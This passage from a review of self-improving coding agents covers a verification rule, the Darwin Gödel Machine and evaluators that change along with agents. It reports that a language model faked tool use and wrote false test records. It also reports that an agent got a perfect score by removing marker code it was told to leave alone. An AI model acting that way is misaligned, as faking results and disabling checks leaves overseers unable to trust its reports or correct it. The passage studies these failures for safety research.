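The new rule escapes the impossibility result because it uses the parameters themselves, and a region around the original controller contains no unsafe changes. The impossibility result assumes that no such region exists in the information the rule uses. Scrivens presents the escape as a fundamental difference between verifying a change and classifying it, but the new rule also just answers yes or no about each change.

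The rule satisfies both of Scrivens's conditions, but the second is about the number of accepted changes, not progress. A program could accept infinitely many changes while staying within a distance m/L of where it began. It can go further only if someone verifies a new starting point. For a language model with about seven billion parameters, Scrivens's proven bound allows only about two ordinary training steps.

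Scrivens also tried the rule on GPT-2, an early language model, and changed 147,456 of its parameters. A change counted as safe if it left the model no more than twice as bad at predicting text, by a standard measure. All 50 changes inside the region passed, but this zero error rate depends on an estimate of L, which Scrivens made from samples and multiplied by five as a precaution. Only eight of the 100 changes outside the region failed, so the test wasn't demanding.

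### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known working system of this kind relies on benchmarks rather than proofs or an error budget. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent, a Python program that uses a language model to read and edit code. The agent can edit its own code too, but the language model stays the same.

Each round of the process has four steps:

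1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model studies the agent's test results and suggests a new feature.
3. The agent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent doesn't have to be better than its parent. The best agent's line of descent includes two drops in score, and a rule that required an improvement every time would have ended that line before it produced the best agent.

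After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new agents had better tools for editing files, and some made several attempts at a task and chose the best one.

Some of the gain carried over when the benchmark or language model changed. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5 per cent of a set of 200 SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent with the same model solved 19 per cent. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, only slightly above the original agent's 20 per cent.

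The Polyglot results also show why fresh tests matter. The system chose its best agent using a sample of 50 tasks, on which that agent scored 38 per cent, but it scored 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour agents that were lucky.

### What the scores leave out

An agent that solved the same tasks but also copied passwords from the computer would get the same score. The benchmark therefore can't show that an agent is safe, or that it will produce only safe successors. Zhang and colleagues call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient". They found no harmful behaviour, but they ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and monitored the changes.

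The researchers found cheating when they gave the system a different goal. The language model sometimes pretended to use a tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which took part in the work, describes a case in which the model wrote a false record of tests that had never run. The agent later read this record and took it as evidence that its code had passed.

Zhang and colleagues then scored agents on how well they avoided such false records. The agent's program put special markers around real tool results. If a marker turned up in the language model's own text, the model had imitated a tool. One agent got a perfect score after only two changes by removing the code that added the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. The check then found no markers, but the underlying problem remained.

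The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when the agents could see that code. This agrees with Moser and colleagues, who say that hiding a rule makes exploitation harder but not impossible. People found the trick by reading the archive's record of code changes, which the score didn't take into account.

An agent can score higher without being able to solve new kinds of task. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) compares two ways of finding a target among 2,187 small programs. Blind search needs 1,094 checks on average, while a search that learns from its mistakes needs about ten and never more than 35. With a limit of 35 checks, switching from the first method to the second would raise the score from 1.6 to 100 per cent, although both can find every program given enough time. Lu recommends choosing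 a successor for real use with an error budget, fresh paired tests and an allowance for differences between the tests and the conditions of use.

### Changing the evaluator as well

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't modify its benchmarks, its archive, its method of choosing parents or its procedure for suggesting improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026) identifies the fixed improvement procedure as a reason the machine is less suited to work other than coding, and presents a system that lets agents rewrite that procedure.

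The original design assumes that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself. Wang and colleagues found that this is not always true, so their Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its descendants' scores. This may lead to better successors, but the scores still come from the same kind of benchmark.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a better score on validation data isn't enough to justify accepting a new program unless the set of programs the agent can reach stays limited relative to the amount of data. An agent that can keep enlarging this set may eventually find a program that scores well on that data by chance.

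*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators change along with the agents. A fixed evaluator can become too easy or have biases that agents learn to exploit. But if each evaluator could approve the next by its own standards, those standards might drift. The system therefore accepts a new evaluator only after comparing it with correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator. Milawa's fidelity claim has a similar role because it holds every new checker to the standard of the original.
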